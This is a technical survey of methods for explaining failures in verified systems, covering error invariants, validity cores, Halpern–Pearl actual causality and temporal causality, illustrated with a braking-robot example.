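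| Design | Minimal diagnoses from x = 1, b = 0 | Minimal diagnosis from the full log | Minimal changes that make the robot brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | {planner}, {brake}, {camera, lidar} | {camera, lidar} | {camera}, {lidar}, {planner}, {brake} |
| planner needs both sensors | {camera}, {lidar}, {planner}, {brake} | {camera, lidar} | {planner}, {brake}, {camera, lidar} |
| override added | no component need be faulty | {camera, lidar} | {brake}, or the override together with any one of camera, lidar and planner |

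The full log gives the same diagnosis for every design, while the changes in the last column differ.

### What matters at each point of a failing run

Ermis, Schäf and Wies, in *Error Invariants* (2012), attach a short condition, called an error invariant, to each point of a failing run. The condition is true when the run reaches that point, and it guarantees that the rest of the run fails. These conditions show how the error travelled through the program, which a list of suspect lines does not.

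Their example starts with a = 0, b = −2, x = 1 and y = 0, and requires x to be at least 0 at the end.

| Point in the run | Error invariant |
|---|---|
| start | x = 1, a = 0, b = −2 |
| after x = x + a | x = 1, b = −2 |
| after x = x + b | x = −1 |
| after y = y + a | x = −1 |

The variable y never appears, so a programmer can ignore it. The invariant x = −1 holds before and after the last statement, so that statement is irrelevant to the failure and the programmer can delete it from the explanation.

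These conditions come from Craig interpolants. Given two formulas A and B that contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share. To obtain an error invariant, one cuts the failing run at some point. A contains the starting values and the statements before the cut, and B contains the statements after it and the required result. Since the run fails, A and B contradict each other. The shared variables carry information across the cut, so the interpolant describes a condition that the first part of the run established and that made failure certain. Many solvers can extract interpolants from the proof of the contradiction.

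Ermis and colleagues then test whether an invariant computed for one point also holds at others. If it does, the statements between those points can be deleted. In the example, the invariant for the start still holds after x = x + a, because a is 0, so a thorough search can delete that statement too, leaving only x = x + b. Testing every invariant at every point requires a number of solver calls that grows with the square of the run's length, so the researchers also developed a faster search.

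They compare the method with BugAssist, which can shorten a run with a single maximum-satisfiability query, whereas their method needs several calls to a theorem prover. But error invariants can condense the shortened run further. For example, if a loop increments a variable many times, one invariant bounding the variable may replace all the increments. Lemberger (2020) describes an implementation in the program verifier CPAchecker that takes the last condition tested before the error as the requirement. Dimovski (2023), in *Error Invariants for Fault Localization via Abstract Interpretation*, computes the invariants without interpolants, by alternating backward and forward analyses that approximate the program's possible states.

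"Irrelevant" here means only that the run would fail without the statement. In the robot whose planner needs both sensors, the invariant c = 0 guarantees that the robot will not brake once the camera has reported 0. This invariant still holds after the lidar reports, so the method may delete the lidar's miss from the explanation. If an engineer then corrected only the camera, the robot would still fail to brake. The invariant l = 0 is equally valid after both reports, and using it would leave the lidar's miss in the explanation instead. In the original design, neither miss alone guarantees the failure, so the invariant has to include both.

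The translation into logic also affects what the method deletes. *Error Invariants for Concurrent Traces* (Holzer, Schwartz-Narbonne and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a bank account that two threads update at once. One thread reads the balance to make a withdrawal. Before it writes the result back, the other thread adds a deposit. The first thread then overwrites the balance with its outdated figure, and the deposit is lost. An ordinary error invariant tracks the first thread's outdated figure, which the deposit does not change. The method therefore deletes the deposit from the explanation, which then no longer shows the bug.

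Holzer and colleagues solve this by adding facts about order to the invariants, for example, that the deposit came after the withdrawing thread's read and before its write. On benchmarks containing bugs from software such as Apache and MySQL, their explanations were much shorter than the original runs and kept the information needed to understand the bugs. Their method requires someone to anticipate that order might matter.

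### What a safety proof relied on

A successful safety proof can also help an investigation if engineers know which parts of the model it used. *Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) defines an inductive validity core as a set of the model's equations that is enough to prove the property. The core is minimal if removing any equation makes the proof fail. In the paper's example, a filter applies a function to its input, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total can never be negative, whatever the function is, so the function's equation does not belong to a minimal core.

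One way to find a minimal core is to remove each equation in turn and try to prove the property again, but this is slow, and for systems with infinitely many states an attempt may never finish. Ghassabani and colleagues instead reuse the original proof, which shows by induction over time that the property holds for the first k steps, and that whenever it holds for k steps in a row it also holds at the next. Such proofs often need additional facts about the system. Their algorithm finds the smallest k that works, discards the additional facts that the proof does not need, and extracts an unsatisfiable core from the equations that remain.

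On 476 models with provable properties, this added an average of 17% to the running time with one solver and 52% with another. The cores were on average about 21% larger than the minimal ones the team could compute for comparison, and in the worst case more than eight times as large. Making a core minimal increased the running time more than thirtyfold on average, and ran for more than an hour on nine of the larger models. A fast algorithm that always finds a minimal core is unlikely, because the researchers prove that checking whether a core is minimal is as hard as model checking.

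For the robot, the minimal cores of a proof that it always brakes for people are {camera, planner, brake} and {lidar, planner, brake}. Reiter's method finds these same sets as conflicts after a failure. If every equation in a core had held during the run, the proof would have applied and the robot would have braked, so a violation means that at least one equation in every core did not hold (or that the system did not begin in a permitted starting state). Engineers can compute the cores before deployment and use them as conflicts after an incident.

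However, a broken equation in one core does not imply a violation. If only the camera fails, the core containing the lidar still guarantees braking. A tool that returned only the camera's core would wrongly suggest that the lidar contributes nothing and that a camera fault removes the guarantee. Ghassabani and colleagues found that the cores from 13 combinations of solver and algorithm were usually almost identical, but for some models they had very little in common. The researchers suspect that this variety sometimes reflects fault tolerance in the design, as it would for the robot. The cores also depend on how the equations are divided. If an engineer had described both sensors in a single equation, the only minimal core would be {sensors, planner, brake}, which would hide the redundancy.

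### Wrong models and missing code

Listing every core or diagnosis solves the problem of non-uniqueness but takes more computing time, and it cannot correct a wrong description of a part. Suppose the robot with the override meets a person while both sensors work, and the engineer uses a model of the original design. The log contains x = 1, c = 1, l = 1, p = 1 and b = 0. The only minimal diagnosis is {brake}, but replacing the brake will change nothing. If the engineer adds the override to the model as built, the contradiction disappears and no component is faulty, because the robot behaved as designed. As with contracts, a design mistake written into the description goes unnoticed. To include the override among the possible faults, the engineer would have to make braking for people a hard constraint, as in Jose and Majumdar's method.

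Missing code is even harder to locate. Jose and Majumdar acknowledge that BugAssist cannot identify a missing statement, because no constraint represents it, and that the tool tries to change existing expressions instead. Eriksson (2026), in *Why does it fail?*, studies such an omission in a railway interlocking, the system that lets a signal turn green only when the route beyond it is safe. He removed the check that one section of track is free, and a solver found a counterexample in which the signal is green while a train occupies that section.

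Eriksson's method explains the counterexample by repeatedly replacing a term such as "safe route" with its definition and keeping the facts that seem most informative, based on a score for each term. The result is a tree with three main branches. The first traces the unsafe route to the occupied section and then to the sensor input that reports it, so an engineer can notice that the signal's logic never uses that input. The second shows that a different route from the same signal is unsafe because the points are not set for it, which is true but harmless. The third is the fact that the signal is green. This is also a valid explanation, since a signal that always stayed red would satisfy the safety rule, but no train could pass it. Eriksson sees no clear way for an algorithm to choose the right branch, because the choice depends on knowing what the railway is for.

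## When one event actually caused another: the Halpern–Pearl definitions

A diagnosis identifies parts that did not work as described, but not which events in the run caused the violation. The usual starting point for finding those events is the but-for test from law, which counts an event as a cause if the result would not have happened without it. The test works for the original braking robot but fails when something else would have produced the same result anyway.

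### Two rocks and one bottle

In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, although nearly everyone would call it the cause. Philosophers call this preemption because one process produces the result and cuts off a backup that would otherwise have produced it.

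In overdetermination, two events are each enough to cause the result, and neither stops the other from taking effect. Halpern's example is a dry forest where lightning strikes just as an arsonist drops a match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The robot whose planner needs both sensors is similar, since either sensor's miss was enough to keep the brake off.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl handled both kinds of case by applying the but-for test under a contingency. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw. But the same test also makes Billy's throw a cause, because the outcome would have depended on it if Suzy had not thrown. A usable definition therefore has to restrict which contingencies are allowed, and the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions do so in different ways.

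### The modified definition

The 2015 version, known as the modified definition, is the simplest. It applies to a structural causal model in a particular context. Let X be one or more endogenous variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an effect if three conditions hold:

1. X = x and the effect both occurred.
2. There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the effect would not occur if we set X to x′ while holding every variable in W at its actual value.
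3. X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions.

The second condition is the main test of causation. When W is empty, it is the but-for test, so any single event that is a but-for cause is also an actual cause. The third condition keeps unnecessary events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When a cause contains several events, Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause".

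To distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's, the model needs variables for whose rock hits the bottle. Suzy's rock hits if she throws, Billy's rock hits if he throws and hers does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. In the actual run, Billy's rock does not hit. If we hold that fact fixed and cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we cancel Billy's throw instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause. In a model with variables for only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy have symmetrical roles, and only their two throws together form a cause.

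### What the earlier versions allowed

Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, a contingency can give variables values they did not actually have, such as "Billy does not throw". A second test limits this freedom. With X at its actual values and the contingency in place, the effect must still occur, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this test because, under the contingency that Suzy does not throw, the bottle survives when we let Billy throw but reset "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of 0.

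Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 version got wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. In fact A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner. Under the contingency that B shoots and C does not, the prisoner's death depends on A, so the 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause even though B never fired the gun. The 2005 version rules this out by requiring the effect to persist when only part of the contingency is in place. If C does not shoot and B, as in the actual case, does not shoot either, the prisoner lives, so A's loading is no longer a cause.

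The modified definition needs no such test, because holding variables at the values they already had cannot change anything by itself. It is also stricter. Halpern proves that every part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both older versions, but not the reverse. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate receives no votes. Under the older versions, the two people who voted for B are causes of A's victory, because if eight of A's supporters had switched to the third candidate, one of B's voters could have made that candidate tie with A by switching too. Under the modified definition, B's voters are not part of any cause of A's victory.

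### Three verdicts on the robot

The effect to explain is that the brake stayed off (b = 0). Leaving aside b itself, the definitions give the following causes.

| Design | Modified definition | 2001 and 2005 versions |
|---|---|---|
| original, p = c or l | c = 0, l = 0 and p = 0, each alone | the same |
| planner needs both sensors, p = c and l | p = 0 alone; c = 0 and l = 0 only jointly | c = 0, l = 0 and p = 0, each alone |
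| override added, o = p and b = p and not o | c = 0, l = 0 and p = 0, each alone, with o held at 0 | the same |

For the stricter planner, correcting one sensor is not enough, even with other variables held at their actual values, so under the modified definition the two misses form one joint cause. The older versions also allow the contingency l = 1, under which correcting the camera alone changes the outcome. They therefore give the same list of causes for the first two designs. The modified definition is more informative for planning repairs here because it distinguishes a robot that one working sensor would have saved from a robot that needed two.

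The override reverses that advantage. Normally it would cancel any braking order, but if we hold o at its actual value of 0 and set p to 1, the robot brakes. The planner's failure to order braking is therefore an actual cause of the violation, even though correcting it alone would not have prevented the violation. The same is true of each sensor's miss. But o = 0 is not a cause under any version of the definition, because the brake can engage only while o is 0. The override's defect is in its equation, and its output in the recorded run happened to be harmless.

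Halpern discusses a story with this structure. A bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there. The man survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, he dies, so the antidote is a cause of his survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern accepts that this verdict is unreasonable, since without the antidote there would have been no poison. An engineer who wants a repair should therefore rerun the model with the proposed correction and hold nothing else fixed.

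### Red dots on a timing diagram

Engineers at IBM used the idea for the more modest purpose of finding where in a counterexample the rule fails. In *Explaining Counterexamples Using Causality*, Beer, Ben-David and colleagues (2009) treat a trace as a grid with one row per variable and one column per step, and look for the cells that caused the first failure. They expanded the paper into a journal article with the same title (2012).

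Only adverse values can be causes. A value is adverse if switching it between 0 and 1 could help satisfy the rule. A cell with an adverse value is a cause if we can switch some set of other adverse cells (possibly none), called the contingency, without removing the failure, and switching this cell as well then removes it. As Baier and colleagues point out, the Halpern–Pearl condition takes this simple form because the model contains no equations linking one cell to another.

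The robot's trace has two such causes, the same two facts that form its contrastive explanations. For the rule "always a and b and c", with all three variables false at the first step, there are three causes, because each variable becomes decisive once the other two have been switched. If each variable can help satisfy a rule with only one of its two values, the causes are exactly the facts that belong to at least one contrastive explanation of the first failure. The list of causes does not show how those facts combine, so two marked cells may mean that both must change or that either change is enough.

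Computing the exact set is NP-complete, which is awkward for a tool that has to respond while someone waits. Beer and colleagues therefore use an approximation whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the trace and the size of the rule. It works through the rule recursively:

- For a single variable, it marks the cell if the value is adverse.
- For "A and B", it collects the marks from whichever parts fail.
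- For "A or B", it collects the marks from both parts if both fail, and otherwise marks nothing.
- For "next A", it moves one step forward and examines A there.
- For "always A", it moves forward to the first step at which A fails and collects the marks there.

The robot's rule is equivalent to "always (not x, or next b)". At step 0, both halves of the "or" fail, so the algorithm marks x at step 0 and b at step 1, which is the exact answer.

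The approximation algorithm can also mark values that are not causes. An IBM research report by the same team, *Explaining a Counterexample Using Causality* (2009), gives the example "a until (b until c)" on a trace where a is true only at step 0 and b and c are never true. The algorithm marks b at step 0, although it is not a cause. Making b true there could help only if b or c were true at step 1, but then a being true at step 0 would already be enough to avoid the failure. According to Chockler, who worked on the tool, the approximation matches the exact causes on all but contrived examples.

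The method became a standard part of RuleBase PE, IBM's hardware verification platform, which shows the causes as red dots on the timing diagram of every counterexample. In one example from the research report, the rule combines six signals, and the counterexample is longer than necessary because the model checker extends its search 20 steps at a time. The dots show the engineer that the failure is at cycle 12. The engineer also sends them with the bug report to the designer, who starts debugging from them. The team reports that the dots substantially reduce the time needed to understand a counterexample, but bases this on experience rather than a measured comparison.

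The tool needs only the trace and the rule, so it works with any model checker and is not limited by the size of the design. Like other tools that use only the log, it cannot mark the robot's camera.

### The cost of checking a cause

Once a model has equations between its variables, the choice of definition affects how hard causes are to check. Halpern compares the three versions.

| Version | Values a contingency may use | When the effect must persist | Complexity of checking a cause |
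|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | any | under the whole contingency | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2005 | any | under every part of the contingency | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | actual values only | no separate test needed | D₁ᴾ-complete |

Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. One can check a proposed set W and new value by solving the equations once. For a joint cause, one must also show that no smaller set works, which is a coNP problem. This puts the full problem in D₁ᴾ, the class of problems that combine one NP condition with one coNP condition. Under the 2001 version, even a correct contingency is hard to verify, because the effect must persist for every choice of variables to reset. Σ₂ᴾ contains problems of this form, in which some choice must pass every test, and D₂ᴾ pairs such a problem with the complement of another. The 2005 version needs D₂ᴾ because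 its causes can contain several events. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) showed this, correcting Halpern and Pearl's earlier claim that single events were always enough.

These are worst-case results, and modern solvers often do much better. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (Ibrahim, Rehwald and Pretschner, 2019) translates the modified definition into a formula for a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. The translation covers models without loops whose variables are all 0 or 1. It fixes the context, reverses the suspected cause, and requires the effect to be absent. Every other variable may either follow its equation or keep its actual value, so the solver chooses W without listing every possible set.

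To test whether the planner's silence is a cause in the robot with the override, the formula requires:

- x = 1, h = 0 and k = 0, as in the recorded run
- p = 1, which reverses the suspected cause
- b = 1, which removes the violation
- o = p, or o = 0
- b = p and not o, or b = 0

The two sensors have similar clauses and stay at 0. The solver can satisfy the formula by setting o = 0. This keeps o at its actual value even though its equation gives a different one, so o belongs to W. Without the option "or o = 0", the formula has no solution, which confirms that the planner's silence is not a but-for cause.

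Ibrahim and colleagues tested 12 models. The largest practical models described the theft of a security master key (36 variables with three suspects, 91 with eight) and a leak in a subsea oil and gas system (41 variables). Trying every possible W often failed to finish within five minutes on models with more than 30 variables. The solver answered every master-key query in less than 1.5 milliseconds. On artificial models with about 4,100 variables, built mainly from binary trees, the reported queries took 3.9 to 7.9 seconds with the basic method and 3.3 to 3.8 seconds with a version that checks the second and third conditions together. Finding the smallest W, needed to compute the degree of responsibility, took up to 19 seconds.

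Real models of that size may be less regular than trees, so the results for larger models are weaker evidence of how the method performs in practice. The method also checks only causes that someone has already proposed. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) addresses the harder task of finding them. It uses approximate algorithms with adjustable precision and divides the search into subproblems in which some variables must take new values, some must keep their actual values, and the rest remain undecided.

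### Same behaviour, different causes

The verdict can depend on how someone wrote the model, and faster solvers do not fix that. Suppose the stricter planner's code reads the camera first and consults the lidar only if the camera reports a person. Many programming languages evaluate "c and l" this way. A faithful model might include a variable v for "the lidar rejects the camera's report", with v = c and not l, and p = c and not v. This planner gives the same order as before for every pair of sensor readings. Yet the camera's miss is now a cause by itself, since setting c to 1 while holding v at 0 makes the robot brake, and the lidar's miss is no longer part of any cause.

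Halpern derives the same kind of result for the forest fire and defends it. Including a variable for the mechanism signals that the mechanism matters. The verdict is reasonable for this code because the planner never read the lidar.

Gössler, Sokolsky and Stefani (2017), in *Counterfactual Causality from First Principles?*, regard this dependence on the model's form as one of the approach's most serious defects. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Brad Weslake, has three switches A, B and C, each with positions −1, 0 and 1. One lamp is on if at least two switches share a position, and a second lamp is on if at least one position is unused. With three switches and three positions, these conditions are equivalent, so the lamps are always both on or both off.

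Suppose A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Moving B or C to 0 turns off both lamps, so their positions are causes of both lamps being on. Moving A doesn't affect the first lamp, since B and C still match. But the second lamp's model has a variable for each position that represents whether it is unused. If we hold "position 1 is unused" at its actual value, false, and move A from 1 to 0, every position counts as used and the second lamp goes off. A's position is therefore a cause of the second lamp being on, but not of the first lamp being on.

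Gössler and colleagues argue that causes should depend on what a model means, not on how it is written. Otherwise, an engineer could replace a component with an equivalent one and get a different explanation of the same failure. They also criticise the field's habit of proposing a definition, finding a story in which it gives a strange answer, and adjusting it. They would instead start from general requirements, such as giving equivalent models the same causes, and build a definition that satisfies them.

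That requirement creates a problem in the rock-throwing story. In the crude model, the bottle shatters if Suzy or Billy throws. The detailed model, which adds variables for the hits, gives the same result for every combination of throws. If the two models count as equivalent, no definition that meets the requirement can classify Suzy's throw, but not Billy's, as a cause of the shattering. One can avoid this by treating the hits as observable facts, so that the models are no longer equivalent. The disagreement is then about which internal events are part of what happened, and equations cannot settle that.

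For the robot with the override, including a real internal signal makes the result less useful. Here f = 1 means that the override is installed, with o = p and f. While the model contains o, f = 1 is not part of any cause under the modified definition, because p = 0 is already a cause with o held at 0. If we remove o and write the brake's equation directly as b = p and not f, the brake behaves identically for every value of p and f. But there are now three causes, each pairing f = 1 with one of p = 0, c = 0 or l = 0, and these are the combinations an engineer would have to correct. Adding every known mechanism is therefore not a safe rule, since the extra detail here removes the defect from the list of causes.

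### What counts as normal

A second group of objections concerns far-fetched contingencies. Suppose the assassin changes his mind and never poisons the coffee, but the bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Under the older versions, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because it would have mattered if there had been poison. In a 2008 paper, Halpern concludes that structural equations alone are not enough, and adds a theory of defaults that describes what normally happens. In a later version, which he developed with the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, a contingency can establish a cause only if it leads to a situation at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote is then not a cause, because a situation in which an assassin poisons an unprotected man's coffee does not meet that standard.

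Even with a normality standard, the older versions sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, an engineer switches a train from the left track to the right, and both tracks are blocked further on. Under the older versions, the switch is a cause of the train's failure to arrive, because it would have mattered if the left track had been clear. The normality standard does not exclude this contingency, because a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition avoids the problem because it only allows variables to be held fixed at their actual values, and the left track was actually blocked.

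For the override, the answer depends on what "normal" means. The planner's silence is a cause only because of a situation in which the planner orders braking and o stays at 0. This override never behaves that way, so if normal means typical of this machine, the situation is abnormal. Neither the planner's silence nor the sensors' misses are then causes, and no event before the brake remains as one. If normal means how an override should behave, staying at 0 when someone needs the brake is normal, and the planner's silence remains a cause. Neither reading identifies the override. An investigator who adds normality to the model has to state and defend the standard, much as they would a component's contract.

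### Whether the model matches the machine

Even a definition that handled every story correctly would give wrong answers about a machine if the equations did not describe that machine. Gössler and colleagues compare using a hand-built causal model to designing a critical system in one formalism and then writing the implementation from scratch in another, with no guarantee that the two agree. They want causal analysis to start from the system's own semantics, a precise description of the runs it can produce, and to remain valid as engineers move between abstract and detailed models. Causes found in a small model should correspond to causes in the full system, and ideally vice versa.

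Their paper sets out this programme but gives no definition that fulfils it, and they acknowledge that existing axioms for counterfactual reasoning capture only basic properties. Halpern knows of no convincing way to prove that any definition is the right one, and judges definitions by their usefulness. An analyst can use his definition today on a model of moderate size, but has to justify that model separately.

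Gössler and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a pump that delivers pain medication and a safety interlock that should stop it when a patient's vital signs become dangerous. After an overdose, an investigator may find that the pump ran slightly fast, that the interlock reacted late, and that the patient was unusually sensitive to the drug. To determine which of these caused the overdose, the investigator needs a model of how the drug acts over time and records of the infusion rate and vital signs. They therefore argue that designers of safety-critical systems should be required to log everything needed to determine the causes of a failure.

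## Causes in systems that run over time

The robot's structural model covers a single braking decision. In practice, the robot makes such decisions indefinitely, and each one affects the next. If it fails to brake, it is closer to the person when its sensors take their next reading. Equations for position, sensor readings and braking would therefore form a loop, which the Halpern–Pearl definitions do not allow. An analyst can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for every step, because later copies then depend on earlier ones and never the reverse. But if the run has no end, the model has infinitely many variables.

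Lists of events also become poor explanations. Suppose a server never answers one client because another client sends a request at every step. A tool that marks causes on the trace would have to mark every request from that second client. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of Temporal Causality*, point out that such marks do not show whether events caused the effect individually or only together, or whether an event in the repeating part of a trace had to happen once or repeatedly. An analyst also has to decide which alternative runs to compare with the actual one. The natural choice is the most similar run, but when there are infinitely many endless runs, a most similar one may not exist.

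### Resetting outputs along the counterexample

*Explaining Hyperproperty Violations* (Coenen, Dachselt and colleagues, 2022) extends Halpern's modified definition to finite-state machines, in which the current state and inputs determine the next state. It explains violations of hyperproperties, which are specifications that relate several runs to one another. Its main example is a security rule that any two runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs, because a difference might let an outsider work out the secret inputs. A counterexample to this rule is a pair of traces.

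| | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1, secret input | off | off | off |
| Run 1, outputs | none | public | public and secret |
| Run 2, secret input | on | on | off |
| Run 2, outputs | none | secret | public and secret |

Neither run has any public input, yet their public outputs differ at step 1. If there is a secret input at step 0, only the secret output is on at step 1, and both outputs are on from step 2. Without that input, the public output comes on at step 1, and if there is then a secret input at step 1, only the secret output is on at step 2.

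A cause here is a minimal set of input events whose reversal removes the violation, where an event is the value of one input at one step of one run. If necessary, we may also apply a contingency, which holds some outputs at their recorded values. If we switch off run 2's secret input at step 0, the two runs agree at step 1. But run 2's secret input at step 1 now takes effect and removes the public output at step 2, so the runs differ there instead. The later input is a backup, like Billy's throw. If we also hold run 2's public output at step 2 at its recorded value, the runs agree throughout, so the secret input at step 0 is a cause by itself. Without contingencies, an explanation that changes only run 2 would have to include both secret inputs, although the later one had no influence on the violation.

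Holding an output fixed is more complicated in a state machine than in a set of equations, because the state also determines what happens next. Coenen and colleagues handle this with a counterfactual automaton. It contains one copy of the system for each step of the counterexample. Transitions from each copy lead into the next, except that those from the last copy lead back to the copy where the counterexample's loop begins. The current copy therefore determines which recorded values apply. Each output also has a reset switch. When the switch is on, the output takes its recorded value for that step instead of following the system's rules, and the run continues from the state with the resulting combination of outputs. In the example, the altered run 2 has its secret input on at step 1. In the original system, that input would take the run from the state with only the public output to the state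 with only the secret output, but the reset at step 2 takes it to the state with both.

This construction needs exactly one state for every combination of outputs. In other systems, the tool can reset only some of the outputs, and the causes it finds may be less precise. The resets also bring back the problem with the robot's override. If the override signal is an output, the automaton can hold it at 0, and each sensor's failure again counts as a cause. Later tools let the user switch contingencies off.

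To avoid testing every set of inputs, the tool first collects candidates. For each step, it gives a solver the recorded values and the false claim that the system did not make the recorded transition. The solver returns an unsatisfiable core, which contains the values that forced the transition. The tool adds inputs that affect the specification directly, then tests sets of candidates in order of size. On six examples, with counterexamples of size 10 to 72, it found all minimal causes in 0.06 to 1.5 seconds. In the example above, HyperVis, an earlier tool that uses only the formula and the traces, highlights the differing public outputs but misses the secret input, which does not appear in the rule.

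### When no alternative is closest

A cause can also be a property of the whole run, such as "client 1 keeps requesting", which a formula or an automaton can describe. In this approach, called temporal causality, the actual run must have both the cause and the effect, the closest runs without the cause must lack the effect, and no narrower property can meet these two conditions.

Finkbeiner and colleagues consider a system with inputs x and y and output e, in a run where x and e are on at every step. The cause of "eventually e" is "eventually x". "Always x" is too narrow, because e would still have occurred if x had been off only at the first step. "y at the first step, or eventually x" describes every run of the system in which e occurs, but it is too broad, because y played no part in this run.

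Closeness depends only on the inputs. One run is at least as close to the actual run as another if every input value it changes is also changed in the other. Under this measure, there may be no closest alternative. Suppose x is on at every step of the actual run and the candidate cause is "x infinitely often". In the alternatives, x is on only finitely often. A run with x on for only the first ten steps is closer than one with x on for only the first step, and keeping x on for more steps always gives a closer run. If a test considers only the closest alternatives, the candidate passes by default because there are none to check.

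Earlier work avoided this by adding conditions to the measure of closeness, which then required more computation as the number of inputs grew. Finkbeiner and colleagues keep the simple measure and change the test, following the philosopher David Lewis. For every run without the cause, there must now be a run at least as close that lacks both the cause and the effect. They prove that this test gives at most one cause, and that a cause always exists unless the same inputs could also have produced a run without the effect. An input sequence belongs to the cause exactly when neither its changes to the actual run nor any part of those changes would have removed the effect.

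This characterisation leads to an algorithm for constructing the cause:

1. Build an automaton that reads the actual run, a nearer run and a farther run side by side, and accepts them if the nearer run is at least as close to the actual one.
2. Require the nearer run to lack the effect and to be one that the system can produce.
3. Remove the nearer run from what the automaton reads. It now accepts every farther input sequence for which some run at least as close avoids the effect.
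4. Take the complement and fix the actual run. The remaining automaton describes the cause.

The researchers' tool, CORP, computed causes for arbiters, which are circuits that decide which client may use a shared resource. In one arbiter that favours a single client, client 0 never received access because the favoured client requested it at every step. For a fair arbiter with four clients and 46 states, CORP took 33 seconds to explain why client 0 received access infinitely often. The resulting automaton had 214 states, although it describes only "client 0 requests access infinitely often". The researchers worked out that short formula by hand, so the tool's output still needs simplifying before an engineer can read it.

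CORP was also tested on circuits that a neural network had designed incorrectly. In one case, the cause of the violation was a combination of four input values in the first three steps, and changing any one of them would have made the circuit comply. On randomly generated systems with up to 1,000 states, the number of states hardly affected the running time. But in these tests, the effect was a single event at the end of a trace of only two or ten steps.

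### What kind of property a cause can be

The cause of an effect at a fixed step can always be described without referring to any later step. Properties of infinite runs cannot be ordered in time this way, since "a infinitely often" does not happen before or after "b infinitely often". In *Closure and Complexity of Temporal Causality*, Carelli, Finkbeiner and Siber (2025) instead ask whether a cause belongs to the same class of properties as its effect.

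The robot's rule is a safety property, meaning that a finite beginning of a run is enough to show any violation, so the violation is what is called a guarantee property. Carelli and colleagues prove that the cause of a guarantee property is also a guarantee property. An investigator can therefore confirm the cause of a safety violation from a finite log of the inputs, even if the robot would have kept running forever. Cause and effect also belong to the same class when the effect is a safety property or a property of the form "infinitely often".

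Other classes do not behave this way. Suppose a is on at every step, and the effect is "a is always on, or at some point it comes back on after being off". The cause is "a is on infinitely often", which is a more complex kind of property than the effect. For any run where a is on only finitely often, there is another run, at least as close to the actual one, where a stays on up to its last "on" step and then goes off for good. That run lacks the effect.

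The paper also shows that causes can be very large. In the worst case, the automaton for the cause grows doubly exponentially with the size of the effect, even for safety and guarantee properties. It also grows exponentially with the number of system states n, with an exponent proportional to n for safety and guarantee effects and to n log n in general. The upper and lower bounds on the growth in n match, so no algorithm that outputs such an automaton can be efficient for every system, although arbiters show that the worst case is not typical.

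### Delays as causes

A brake may engage correctly but too late. Finkbeiner, Jahn and Siber (2024) explain such failures in *Counterfactual Explanations for MITL Violations* using timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A run consists of actions and the delays between them, and either can be a cause.

In their example, two identical components must never be in a critical section at the same time, and each has to stay there for exactly three time units. Component 1 enters after 1 time unit and component 2 after 2, so they overlap. The four causes are each component's initial delay and each component's decision to enter. For instance, there would have been no violation if component 2 had waited until component 1 left.

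Component 1's decision to enter counts as a cause only with a contingency. Entering and leaving are the same action in different states. If component 1 does not enter at time 1, the action that originally made it leave at time 4 makes it enter instead, while component 2 is still inside. To avoid the violation, the but-for test must therefore also change either that later action or the delay before it. With a contingency, the later action can still take component 1 outside the critical section, as in the original run, so the first entry is a cause by itself.

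A delay can take infinitely many values, so a program cannot try them all. The researchers instead construct a new network of timed automata that contains all the alternative runs and search it with a model checker. Contingencies can reset a component's location or a clock shared by the whole network. A prototype computed causes on several benchmarks from the literature in a time the researchers consider reasonable.

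### Sufficient reasons within a system

Frenkel and Rutman Moshe define sufficient reasons as sets of recorded inputs that would have guaranteed the violation, and they consider only runs that the system can produce.

Their example is a biased arbiter with two users. It grants every request by user 1, but grants requests by user 2 only until user 1 first makes a request. Suppose both users make requests at every step, and the specification says that user 2 must eventually receive access. User 1's request at step 0 is a minimal sufficient reason for the violation, because after it user 2 will never receive access, whatever either user does.

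Suppose the specification forbids user 1 from ever receiving access. Each of user 1's infinitely many requests is enough by itself to cause the violation, so avoiding the violation requires removing them all. If the effect is instead "user 1 receives access infinitely often", no minimal set of requests exists, because any infinite set of user 1's requests is enough and remains enough after one is removed.

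In this example, the minimal repairs are also no longer the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, as they are for finite logs. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe prove that every minimal change that avoids the effect still includes at least one event from each minimal reason. But when there are no minimal reasons, the empty set counts as a hitting set, and changing nothing does not avoid the effect.

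The researchers therefore also define a temporal reason, a property of the inputs that holds in the actual run and guarantees the effect in every run of the system that has it. There is always exactly one minimal temporal reason, which is the broadest such property. For the effect "user 1 receives access infinitely often", the minimal reason is "user 1 makes requests infinitely often". A program can compute the minimal reason by combining the system with an automaton for the effect and then ignoring the outputs.

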